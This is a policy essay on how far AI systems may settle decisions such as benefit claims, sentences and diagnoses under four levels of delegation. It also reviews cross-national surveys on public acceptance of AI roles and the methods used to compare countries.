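# Setting limits on AI decision-making across cultures that disagree about values

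## What it means to let a machine decide, and what a limit is

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting it settle, wholly or in part, a matter that a person would otherwise settle. The system decides when its output settles the matter, as when an agency pays or stops paying because of that output. The word "decides" does not imply that the machine has a mind or intentions. Benefit offices, hospitals and courts already delegate some decisions this way. People disagree, both between and within countries, about which matters a machine may settle and how much control a human must keep. Governments, companies and professional bodies still write rules about this, and the rules bind people on every side of the disagreement.

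### One claim at four levels

When a woman claims disability benefit because a back injury keeps her from working, the agency has to establish what she can still do, apply the eligibility rules and set an amount. It can divide that work between staff and software in four ways, called the levels of delegation. They differ in who can change the outcome and who answers for an error.

At level 1 the machine advises. Software sorts a claimant's medical records or suggests an amount, and a caseworker decides. The caseworker can change anything, and the caseworker and the agency answer for the result. The US Department of Veterans Affairs describes its process this way. One of its officials told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*. But a caseworker needs time and reliable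 information. At the same hearing, with 600,000 claims pending, a congresswoman pointed to cuts of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and said the tools often produce incorrect information. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported similar complaints from the department's employees.

Software can also steer a decision that a human formally makes. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the program that disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use. The program fixes the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. Reasoning that the screens leave out never enters the file, so a court that later reads the file has no reason to ask about it.

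At level 2 the machine decides unless a human objects. The program sets the woman's amount, and the amount stands if the caseworker does nothing. The caseworker can still change the outcome and is still responsible for it, but an official with hundreds of files to clear will let most amounts stand. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper that sorts systems by the user's role, describes a similar arrangement in which the user approves only the risky steps. It lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" in that arrangement as an open question.

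Australia is moving close to level 2. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for about 750,000 people, and its staff have used tools that draft plans they can amend. Lyons (2025), in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*, used an internal briefing to describe the system that will replace this one. An assessor will interview the person, and a tool called I-CAN will turn the answers into a budget. The official who signs the plan can accept the assessment or ask for a new one, but cannot change the budget. "It's not a recommendation," a director told staff, after one of them had said it was unclear who would be making the decision about funding. The agency says publicly that trained staff will always approve plans, as quoted in Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. Both statements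 can be true, so an official's signature is weak evidence of the level. The new assessments begin in 2027, according to Plan Partners' *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*.

At level 3 the machine decides and a human reviews on request. The woman's refusal letter goes out before anyone has read her file, but a reviewer can change the outcome if she asks. The agency answers only for errors that somebody contests. How well this protects people depends largely on the reviewer's powers. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, criticised the May 2026 version of the Australian reform Bill on this point. The Bill let programs exercise discretion, but only the agency's chief executive could replace a program's decision with a better one, and the chief executive had no duty to consider anybody's request. Lyons also reported legal advice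 that the appeals tribunal would lose its power to amend a plan itself and could only order the agency to reassess the person.

That would be a real loss. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency to the tribunal, and according to Lyons, the agency's decision changed in 73% of them. People who appeal are not a random sample, so this figure is not an error rate for the whole scheme. Parliament passed an amended Bill on 19 August 2026, according to NDIS (2026), but Ability News' *The end of the NDIS* reports that Senator David Pocock still found its automation provisions unacceptable.

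At level 4 the machine decides alone. No official will review the woman's claim, even if she asks. Managers can read the logs and switch the whole system off, but they have no procedure for changing her result. The pure case is rare in public benefits because people can usually go to court eventually, but cases close to it still do serious harm. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, describes Michigan's unemployment system, which accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, and the state paid $20 million years later, after litigation. An institution did answer for the errors, but no individual official had made a decision to answer for.

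Engineers have used longer scales than this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own scale for automated driving. A scale for software development in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) distinguishes "optional veto" from full automation, as ours distinguishes level 2 from the levels above it. But most of these scales describe what is left for the operator or user to do. In a benefit claim, the person who can veto the decision is not the person who lives with the result, and the four levels track whether the person affected can get the person with the veto to act.

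### Two more decisions

Much of what is true of benefit claims is not true of other decisions, so it helps to consider two more examples, a criminal sentence and a diagnosis of stroke.

| Level | Criminal sentence | Stroke diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Machine advises | A program estimates the risk of reoffending; the judge sets the sentence | Software marks a suspected clot on the scan; the doctor makes the diagnosis |
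| 2. Machine decides unless a human objects | The program's sentence stands unless the judge objects at the hearing | The treatment order goes out unless the doctor on duty stops it |
| 3. Machine decides, human reviews on request | The sentence begins at once; a judge looks at it if the convicted person appeals | Treatment begins, or the patient goes home; a doctor looks again if somebody asks |
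| 4. Machine decides alone | No judge looks at the case | No doctor looks at the scan |

Level 3 differs greatly between the two columns. A prisoner can appeal from a cell, but a stroke patient who can no longer speak cannot ask for a review, and the damage is done within hours.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports what 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States thought a human adds to decision-making. In workshops held in late 2019, participants credited humans with compassion and with judgement of things that are hard to specify. They also valued what the researchers call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria, for example because of a family catastrophe, even when the data are right and the rule is correctly applied. The groups were small and the scenarios hypothetical,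 so the study identifies reasons but does not measure how common they are.

The benefit claim affects a person's income and daily care. An agency can usually repair a wrongful refusal with back payment, though not always in time. The Contrarian describes Omega Young, a cancer patient whom Indiana's automated system cut off for missing an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. In this kind of case, people seem to value human involvement most for the chance to negotiate. One British participant, who worked in social housing, was happy for a chatbot to explain how to pay the rent, but wanted tenants who couldn't pay to be able to explain why to a human.

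A missed stroke can cost patients their life, speech or movement, and most of the damage cannot be undone. Some participants wanted a human involved here too, but many put accuracy and speed first. One Finnish participant remarked that a good explanation is little consolation to a patient who has died. Participants gave human judgement more weight when they discussed treatment. German participants said that the decision to replace a hip depends on how much the patient suffers, and they doubted that a computer could judge that.

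A criminal sentence takes away liberty, and in some countries life. An appeal court can shorten a prison term but cannot give back the months already served. Woodruff and colleagues noted that a trial, like a medical decision, may be a person's only real chance, whereas someone turned down by one bank can try another, but they did not test sentencing. The usual argument for a human judge is that he or she can weigh remorse and show mercy, and must face the defendant and give reasons in public.

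### Limits and human control

A limit is a rule that bars a level of delegation for a kind of decision, or attaches conditions to it. For example, "No program may refuse a disability claim" bars levels 2 to 4 for refusals but does not restrict approvals. Brennan and colleagues similarly propose that programs should generally not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person. They point out that every example of automation in the government's explanatory memorandum was a rejection.

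The common minimum is the set of limits that apply everywhere, whatever stricter limits a country or community adds. If the minimum were that a person must be able to reverse any refusal of benefits, one country could adopt only that limit and its neighbour could require level 1 throughout.

Human control is a person's real ability to understand, change, stop or reverse what a system decides. The Australian official who signs an I-CAN plan can delay it by asking for a new assessment but cannot change the budget, and it is unclear whether that official understands how the answers became a dollar figure. The agency denied that I-CAN was an automated system on the grounds that trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues replied that involving a human makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

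People can also exercise control before a system runs. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes the higher levels of autonomy as a shift from supervising a system while it runs to setting its rules in advance. People who write those rules do have some control, often over thousands of cases at once, but they have none over the claim of the woman with the back injury, which they will never see.

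### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance means that people approve of a delegation or go along with it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, defines it more narrowly as willingness to use AI. But a benefit claimant rarely gets to choose whether AI is used, so going along has to count as well. Acceptability means that the delegation is justified. People can accept an unjustified delegation or reject a justified one.

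Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Staff then decide each case. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers who say that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, and that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Suppose the new model had the same fault, and four in five voters approved of it because it saved money and hardly any of them would ever face a review. Their approval would be genuine, but it would not justify the model to a disabled claimant going through a third review whose file has no errors.

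Now suppose that a program misses 60 strokes in every thousand, that the doctors at the same hospital miss 100, and that most patients insist on a doctor's diagnosis. If the hospital defers to the patients, it will miss 40 more strokes in every thousand. The patients' opinion does not settle whether the hospital should use the program, but it still matters, because people who distrust the program may stay away from the hospital, and then some of those 40 strokes would be missed anyway.

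### Value pluralism, relativism and disagreement about facts

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, that they can conflict, and that no single ranking or common measure orders them in every case. The benefit claim involves such a conflict. The Australian agency defends its new model as more consistent, and treating like cases alike is a real value. So is the leniency that the workshop participants hoped to get from a human official. An agency that wants more of one will often have to give up some of the other, and a pluralist doubts that any formula can determine how much consistency to give up for a given amount of leniency.

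Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or outlook. For a relativist, "no machine should send a person to prison" may be true for one society and false for another, with no further question of which society is right. A pluralist can agree that two societies with different rules are both reasonable, since each has ranked real values in a defensible way, but can also say that a third society is mistaken because it gives no weight to a defendant's interest in a hearing.

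Some disagreements involve neither view. Two ministers with the same values may still disagree about I-CAN because one believes it works for rare conditions and the other doubts it, and a decent trial could settle that. Disagreements often mix facts and values. The participants who wanted humans to weigh factors that are hard to specify also believed that AI could not weigh them. That belief is partly a claim about what machines can do, and they expressed it before conversational language models were in general use. Woodruff and colleagues thought it was probably accurate for most systems then in production but might not remain so.

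### The difficulty, and the order of work

Suppose that an international body barred everything above level 1 for refusals of disability benefit. Little would change in a country with plenty of caseworkers. In a country with few, claimants would wait longer, and the body would have decided for them that personal attention matters more than speed. Any uniform limit imposes somebody's ranking of values. Without a common limit, though, the woman's protection depends on whether she lives in a country that gives her a caseworker who can change the result or one that gives her a letter and a phone queue. The people who lose most under a weak rule are often badly placed to get it changed.

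Whoever has to set limits, or judge limits that others have set, can take the problem in this order:

1. Find out what people accept, for each kind of decision and in each country.
2. Find out why their answers differ, which may have more to do with institutions, beliefs about facts or the wording of a survey than with values.
3. Judge which of the differences deserve room.
4. Draft a minimum of human control that people with different values can each support.
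5. Compare the draft with the laws and treaties already in force.
6. Settle how far countries and communities may go their own way above the minimum.
7. Consult the public, and combine conflicting answers by a procedure that the losing side has reason to respect.
8. Write the result into standards that engineers and inspectors can apply, and keep it open to challenge.

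## What people accept, by kind of decision and by country

Surveys of what people accept can seem to contradict each other, in large part because researchers ask different questions. Some ask people what they would use, others make them choose between a human and an algorithm, and others ask whether a machine should ever decide a particular matter. None of the studies below compares the four levels of delegation, so readers have to infer from the wording which level respondents probably had in mind.

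### Which roles people would hand over

Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, made the broadest comparison, covering 35 countries. They used an online survey of adult internet users that Ithra, a Saudi cultural centre, ran with the consultancy PSB Insights in July and August 2023. They excluded 4,024 people who had completed less than half of the survey, which left 30,994. Respondents could somewhat or strongly agree or disagree with four statements, with no neutral option. Two of the statements were "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" and "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher". The other two were about using a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" and an AI companion for support "in day-to-day tasks". The study counted anyone who agreed, even somewhat, as willing.

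| Role for AI | Average of 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country | Men (estimate) | Women (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companion | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| Mental-health adviser | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% | 71.3% | 63.6% |
| Teacher | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% | 49.3% | 34.8% |

The estimates for men and women come from a statistical model and are for a person with average traits, so both can be higher than the average share.

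The wording probably accounts for some of this order. People said what they would *use* for the top two roles and what they would *let* happen for the bottom two. The mental-health statement concerned a minor problem and mentioned only talking. Many respondents may have taken "companion" to mean something like a voice assistant, and Yankouskaya and colleagues concede that the loose term may have inflated the figure. The doctor statement comes closest to delegation in the strict sense, because it includes no human who checks the diagnosis. But all four statements describe a service that respondents choose for themselves or their child, whereas in the benefit claim an agency decides about a person who has no choice in the matter.

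Acceptance varies more by country than by role. Average acceptance differs by 30 points between an AI companion and an AI doctor, but acceptance of an AI doctor differs by nearly 46 points between the most and least willing countries. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China were among the more willing, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the less willing, and Mexico, Brazil and South Korea were in between. If a rule permitted whatever half the public accepts, AI diagnosis would be legal in some of these countries and illegal in others.

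The order of the roles was the same in every statistical model the researchers tried. Answers about the four roles were also correlated, so someone who would accept an AI teacher would probably accept an AI doctor too. This suggests that acceptance in a country rises or falls for all four roles together, while their order stays roughly the same. The order does vary somewhat, since the lowest national figure for the teacher (24.9%) is below the lowest for the doctor (25.6%), which means that in at least one country people were more willing to accept an AI doctor than an AI teacher.

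Trust in online information predicted willingness to accept AI better than any other individual trait in the study. Yankouskaya and colleagues compared people one standard deviation below the average with people one standard deviation above it, roughly the least trusting sixth of the population with the most trusting sixth. The estimated chance of accepting an AI doctor rose from 30.4% to 54.5%, and of accepting an AI teacher from 38.2% to 61.6%. The chance of accepting an AI companion rose only from 82.0% to 90.8%. However, the study measured trust with a single question, and the paper contradicts itself about the scale. It describes the scale as running up to complete trust, then says in the same sentence that higher scores mean less trust. The direction of the effect depends on which description is right. Yankouskaya and colleagues interpret the result as showing that trusting people are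 more willing. This is plausible and fits the earlier work they cite, but a survey at one point in time cannot show that trust is the cause.

Women were less willing than men to accept AI in all four roles, and the gap hardly changed with trust, optimism, anxiety or loneliness. The model predicts that most men would accept an AI teacher and most women would not. A government that reports only a national figure near 50% could miss this kind of disagreement.

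Individual traits explain only part of the difference between countries. The top and bottom countries were still nearly 30 points apart after adjustment for all of these traits. Yankouskaya and colleagues offer several explanations, such as weak public services and national enthusiasm for technology, but could not test them with their data. They also warn that online surveys often reach too many urban, educated people, and that their survey's design and weighting were not suited to comparing countries. The figures for single countries are therefore less certain than reporting them to a decimal place implies.

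The level people accept may differ little between neighbouring rich countries. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine*, a study of life-threatening heart disease in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, reports broadly similar answers in all three. Participants welcomed software that predicts a patient's personal risk, expected openness about it, and strongly preferred to share decisions with their doctors. Few supported delegating decisions to an algorithm. In this report's terms, they accepted level 1 and were wary of anything above it.

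### A person or an algorithm

Most people prefer a human to an algorithm as the decision-maker, at least for serious decisions. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm to make each of ten decisions. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Human brain vs AI*, the countries were Germany, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the decisions included promotions, layoffs, health choices and family holidays. A strong majority preferred the human in every country.

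Kaiser and colleagues also tested how much brief information changes people's preferences. Reading about the human's expertise raised the majority preferring a human by 3 percentage points, while reading about the data behind the algorithm cut it by 11. Reading both cut it by 8 points, the sum of the two effects. The researchers call the effect of information modest, and a strong majority can remain one after losing 11 points. Experience seemed to matter more. Among people with good experiences of algorithms, those who read about the data tended to prefer the algorithm. This is a correlation, and people who like algorithms may also remember their experiences with them more favorably.

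The forced choice makes the results less useful for setting limits, because respondents could not choose software plus a person with the power to overrule it, which is the arrangement most rules on AI try to secure. The algorithm's task also varied between questions. In the holiday question, respondents chose who should *recommend* a destination, so the algorithm was only at level 1. A preference for a travel agent's recommendation is a poor reason for a ban.

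An earlier pilot, Sunstein and Reisch's *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), did not find this majority for humans. Its groups were about equally divided when respondents knew nothing about the human or the algorithm, and shifted strongly towards the algorithm once they read about its data. Sunstein and Reisch called these findings highly preliminary, and the national samples deserve more weight, but the pilot is a reason not to treat the preference for humans as constant.

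The preference for human decision-makers shrinks a good deal when people can see how well each side performs. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* describes an experiment in which respondents judged decision-makers by their performance figures. In one part, respondents chose between a human and an algorithm whose figures were drawn from the same distributions, so neither was better on average. They still picked the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in a crime scenario (about 54% to 46%, with 1,567 respondents) and by 4.3 points in a loan scenario (about 52% to 48%, with 1,416 respondents). Performance does not explain this small advantage, which is larger where liberty may be at stake.

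Consumers may not be very attached to human decision-makers in everyday matters. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes surveys in which people chose algorithms far more often than you would expect from most commentary, and based their choices mainly on cost, errors and speed. They wanted a person involved as the stakes rose. They also tended to keep whichever option they had at the start, so if an agency makes the machine the default, many people will stay with it, and the agency can later cite this as evidence of acceptance.

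People may also approve of an arrangement beforehand but be less happy with its results, which a survey taken only before a system starts would miss. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% of participants in one experiment wanted an algorithm rather than a person to decide how much they earned for a set of tasks, yet they were generally happier with decisions made by people. They tolerated a loss from the algorithm if its decision followed some principle of fairness, but reacted badly if it followed none.

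### Sentences, and the rules everyone lives under

People may reject an AI judge because they think AI judges badly. The Collective Intelligence Project tried to remove that reason in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey, in 2026, by asking people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Of the 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 70.6% still said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. "Never set" would bar levels 2 to 4 but allow a judge to read an AI risk estimate before sentencing.

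Some respondents may not have believed the supposition, since people find it hard to reason from a premise they think false. Still, doubts about accuracy alone do not easily explain the answers. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, whereas the AI "is not affected at all". This argument suits lawmaking better than criminal sentencing, since legislators live under the laws they pass but judges do not serve the sentences they impose. Extending it to courts would require another premise, perhaps that a judge could one day be put on trial, or knows what it is to fear prison.

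The same respondents were also reluctant to hand decisions to other people. Asked how they would most like their community to decide things, 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, 8.4% chose a human who does so, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. They often preferred an AI's help to a human's, by 47.8% to 28.0% for decisions on spending local taxes and by 40.9% to 22.2% for rules about online content. Most of them objected to losing the decision, since a dislike of machines would not produce this pattern.

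Support also fell as the AI moved from helping people towards replacing them. While 38.0% said AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new rules on the common ground it found. Similarly, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI writing their arguments and 26.6% with one representing those arguments, but only 9.5% with one attending a meeting in their place.

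The project's sample limits what anyone can conclude from these numbers. Participants need reliable internet access and are recruited through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds (67%) are under 35, and the sample leans towards urban and digitally engaged people. The project describes the round as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll, and did not aim for precision about single countries. That description is more careful than the phrase "representative sample of the globe" in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. The skew towards the young may understate the opposition, because aversion to algorithms is especially persistent among older people, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Nobody knows how people without reliable internet would answer, and many of them depend on the public services that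 governments are automating.

Sentencing and lawmaking are extreme cases, and people are more divided about government use of algorithms in general. Magistro and her co-authors gave 17,000 people in 16 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, a list of reasons why a government might use algorithms and AI. A narrow majority, 55.6%, supported more than half of the reasons, and the result was fairly consistent across countries. But people can support a reason without accepting any particular level of delegation. For example, someone who wants faster benefit payments may still want a caseworker to make every refusal.

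### Moral judgement and settled rules

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants disliked machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good. Bigman and Gray traced this to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. They tried remedies, including limiting the machine to advice, but the aversion was hard to remove.

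Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels gave a different explanation in 2022. They argued that people expect an algorithm to maximise some measurable result, and object when a decision involves a moral trade-off that they do not want anyone to settle by calculation. If that is the objection, people might accept a machine that follows firm rules, but if they object because machines have no feelings, better software will not help much.

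*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 participants in 12 countries, gives the second explanation some support. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. The gap was larger for utilitarian advice, which favours the best overall result even if somebody suffers for it, than for deontological advice, which holds to duties and prohibitions whatever the result. Participants still moved their own moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

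That last finding casts doubt on the view that level 1 is harmless. A judge or caseworker may sincerely say that they do not trust a program's advice and still shift their decision towards it. Stated trust is therefore a poor measure of who is deciding, as the Australian official's signature was.

People also distinguish between deciding what is right and checking that others meet a standard. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 participants, about half of whom considered AI in a moral compliance role and half in a moral decision-making role. Average preference for AI was 46.9 in the compliance role and 34.5 in the decision-making role, with standard deviations of 38.4 and 34.9, so opinions varied widely within each group. When participants explained their judgements, 35% of the compliance group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives,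 compared with 18% of the decision-making group.

One experiment of this size cannot support a claim about cultures, but the ninth Global Dialogue had a similar result. Only 3.7% of participants wanted an AI to decide for their community, but 33.0% would prefer a quick answer from an AI that applies existing rules over a longer meeting in person. The two questions offered different choices, so the size of the gap means little. In the benefit claim, applying a rule would mean checking whether the claimant has paid enough contributions, while making a judgement would mean deciding whether her family catastrophe excuses a missed deadline. Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops wanted a human for the second task. Most claimants cannot tell whether a given program applies a settled rule or makes a judgement that only looks like one.

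### Permission, and a way to put things right

More than a thousand people took part in the sixth round of the Global Dialogues, which covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or transferring money. The questions were about agents that handle money, suggest medical actions or organise family logistics. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten respondents preferred an agent that asks permission before it acts, even if it is slower. This amounts to level 1, since the agent does nothing until the user agrees.

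People answering a survey don't experience the delay, and busy users may approve requests without careful review, just as busy officials do. The figure is good evidence that people want to keep the power to refuse, but weaker evidence that they would use it carefully.

Support for human backup was higher still. Even among people who use AI at work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important. Neither answer implies that a human should make every decision in advance. Someone could accept level 3 for a small payment and still want a person to step in if it goes wrong.

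Regions differed more over whom they trust. About one in three participants in Asia said they generally trusted AI companies, and confidence in government was lower there. Participants in Europe tended to trust public institutions and regulation. Those in Africa and the Middle East trusted AI moderately and strongly wanted human oversight, while North Americans were split. People in all these regions may therefore support a right to human review but disagree about whether a company, a ministry or a court should provide the reviewer. Given the sample, these differences are tentative and need testing in better surveys.

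### General mood is a different measure

The best-known international polls on AI measure how people feel about it rather than what they would delegate to it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was about half in the United States, Italy and Brazil, and 16% in South Korea. The same year, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether products that use AI made them excited and whether such products made them nervous. About half said yes to each question.

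How people feel about AI in general is a poor guide to how willing they are to delegate decisions to it. South Korea and Brazil are far apart in Pew's survey, yet Yankouskaya and colleagues place both in their middle group. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* puts France in the less negative group of the nine countries it covers, although France was among the least willing to delegate. Feelings about AI in a particular field are also a poor guide. YouGov found people most positive about AI's effect on health care and everyday tasks, but people in the 35-country survey were least willing to hand over the role of doctor. These views are consistent, since someone can hope that AI will find tumours earlier and still want a doctor to give the diagnosis.

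Trust in chatbots is also a poor guide to whether people would let AI make decisions. In the 2025 rounds of the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But in round 9 only 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than representatives do, and nearly two-thirds would never let it decide the rules. Trust in the chatbots (55%) was also higher than trust in the companies behind them (about 34%). In education, 80.7% considered AI a valuable tool, while only about half of the respondents in the 35-country survey would let an AI teach their child. The samples differ, but so do the questions, since using AI as a tool is different from letting it teach.

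### What is stable and what moves

| | Finding | Evidence and its reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | The rough order of domains: people hand over everyday support more readily than teaching or diagnosis | Yankouskaya and colleagues, 35 countries. Wording explains part of it, and teacher and doctor change places in at least one country |
| Stable | A preference for a human when the only alternative is an algorithm and the matter is serious | Kaiser and colleagues, six countries. Its size depends on what respondents know |
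| Stable, on weaker evidence | The wish to give permission first and to have a person correct errors | Collective Intelligence Project, round 6. Broad international participation, but no national samples |
| Moves | The overall level of willingness | From 25.6% to 71.3% for an AI doctor. For all four roles together, the adjusted gap between countries is still nearly 30 points |
| Moves | Whom people trust to answer for AI | Companies more often in Asia, public institutions more often in Europe, according to the Collective Intelligence Project |
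| Moves | General mood | From 16% mainly concerned in South Korea to about half in the United States, according to Pew. This does not measure delegation |

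## Finding out what lies behind a difference between countries

India and Saudi Arabia were among the countries most willing to hand roles to AI in the 35-country survey. They were also among the most afraid of AI in the survey reported in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2024). The same people may expect AI to do a lot of good and a lot of harm. Or people in those countries may agree more readily with survey statements and pick higher numbers, in which case neither result is much evidence of what they think about AI. Someone who read only one of the surveys could confidently draw opposite conclusions about Indian or Saudi values, depending on which one it was.

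A gap between two national averages can come from the wording of a question, how people use the answer scale, or who took part. It can also come from what people believe AI can do, how much they trust the human who would otherwise decide, and how much experience they have with AI. It makes sense to check these explanations in that order and attribute to values only what they leave unexplained. The early checks take little effort and can make the later ones pointless, for example by showing that respondents in two countries understood a question differently.

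### Wording, scales and samples

The answers to the loosely worded "companion" question in the 35-country survey show how researchers can detect ambiguous wording. A companion that helps with day-to-day tasks could be a friend or a calendar. Yankouskaya and colleagues had expected loneliness to be the strongest predictor of the answers, but lonely respondents were only an estimated 0.2 percentage points more likely to say yes than those who were not lonely. If most respondents had been thinking of company, you would expect a larger gap, so they probably had help with tasks in mind.

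The translated word may suggest an assistant in one language and a friend in another, which makes answers harder to compare. The survey team used back-translation, in which a second translator turns the question back into the original language. This catches outright mistranslations, but not ambiguity in the original. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that future surveys describe the same short scenario to everyone.

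Even a clear question can mislead if people use the answer scale differently. Measurement equivalence is the condition that a question measures the same thing in each group compared. To test it, researchers usually ask several questions about one attitude and model the answer to each as

answer = starting point + weight × attitude + error.

A survey question's starting point is the answer that a person with a neutral attitude would give, and its weight is how much the answer changes with the attitude. If the weights are equal in two countries, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. To compare averages, they need equal starting points as well. Suppose people in two countries are equally willing to see an AI doctor, but politeness in one adds half a point to every answer on a five-point scale. The national averages will then differ by half a point although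 the attitudes are the same.

Surveys about AI often ask only one question per role, which makes this test impossible. Yankouskaya and colleagues fitted a model in which one general willingness lies behind the answers about all four roles. The model fit well, but they had pooled all the countries together, so the result does not show that the starting points are equal in Egypt and France. The internal consistency of their three-question loneliness scale also varied between countries, from 0.65 to 0.89 on a measure with a maximum of 1.

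Comparing ranks partly corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale, and Dong and colleagues published their data partly so that others could do this. If people in India added ten points to every answer, the order of their fears would stay the same. AI judges ranked first or second among six occupations by level of fear in all 20 countries, which differences in scale use cannot easily explain. Those differences could explain why average fear was above 64 out of 100 in India and below 53 in Japan. But ranks also lose real information, since a country where people fear every use of AI can look the same as one where they fear none of them much.

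The next step is to check who answered. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues, 2023) compared 302 participants in India with 351 in OECD countries. Participants played the operator of a drone system on rescue or counter-terrorism missions, with a human expert for some decisions and an AI for others. Those in India trusted the human more on every measure, while those in OECD countries thought the human was more morally trustworthy but the AI was more capable.

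This difference may not be cultural, because the two groups came from different recruitment platforms and differed in many ways. The Indian participants were 35 years old on average and the others 25. Women made up 24% of the Indian group and 58% of the other, and 81% of the Indian group had studied mathematics, compared with 36% of the other. These characteristics do not explain the gap in trust in the AI's abilities, which grew from 0.44 to 0.62 points when Agrawal and colleagues controlled for them. But no control can separate the effect of country from that of platform, because all the Indian participants came from the same platform. The effect was also small, as the difference between the groups in which expert they thought more capable accounted for less than 3% of the variation in those ratings.

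People who drop out can distort a sample too. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (2025) had data from 3,260 people in 20 countries but used only the 1,921 who answered every question, and their average age was 26. If the people who dropped out in Japan differed from those who dropped out in Nigeria, comparing the rest would be misleading.

### What a job requires and what AI could do

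Dong and colleagues tested whether people fear AI in an occupation because they think AI lacks the qualities that occupation needs. They surveyed 500 people in each country, representative by age and gender, about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI "at its full potential" could have these eight traits, and then how afraid they were of AI in each occupation.

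For each person and occupation, the researchers counted the traits on which the person thought AI could reach the level the job requires. Suppose someone thinks a judge needs 90 for fairness and 80 for intelligence, and that AI could reach 70 for fairness and 95 for intelligence. Only intelligence counts as a match. The count runs from 0 to 8, and the researchers predicted that people with higher counts would be less afraid. Both ratings come from the same person, so a habit of giving high numbers should largely cancel out in the count, but not in the fear rating.

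They also checked that the countries really differed, since averages of 500 people vary somewhat by chance. They built 20 synthetic countries, each consisting of 500 answers drawn at random from all the countries combined. Depending on the occupation, the variance of average fear was 1.0 to 4.2 between the synthetic countries and 13.2 to 37.1 between the real ones, which is far more than chance would produce. However, a translation problem or a national habit of picking high numbers would produce the same result, because it would affect the real countries and not the synthetic ones. The real differences are also fairly modest, with standard deviations of about 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale.

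The researchers' prediction held, but much better for averages than for individuals. Among individuals, each extra match was associated with about one point less fear, and the number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variance, compared with 40% when the researchers used the average for each occupation in each country. Averaging over 500 people removes most of what is peculiar to each person, such as a bad experience or a film, and leaves what they have in common. The model could therefore help a ministry guess how the public will react to AI managers, but it is almost no help in predicting how a particular citizen will react.

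Even the 40% figure overstates how well the model explains national differences, because some of it comes from differences between occupations that are similar everywhere. When Dong and colleagues allowed each occupation its own general level of fear, the count explained about 15%. The test on averages was also exploratory, whereas the researchers had registered the individual test in advance.

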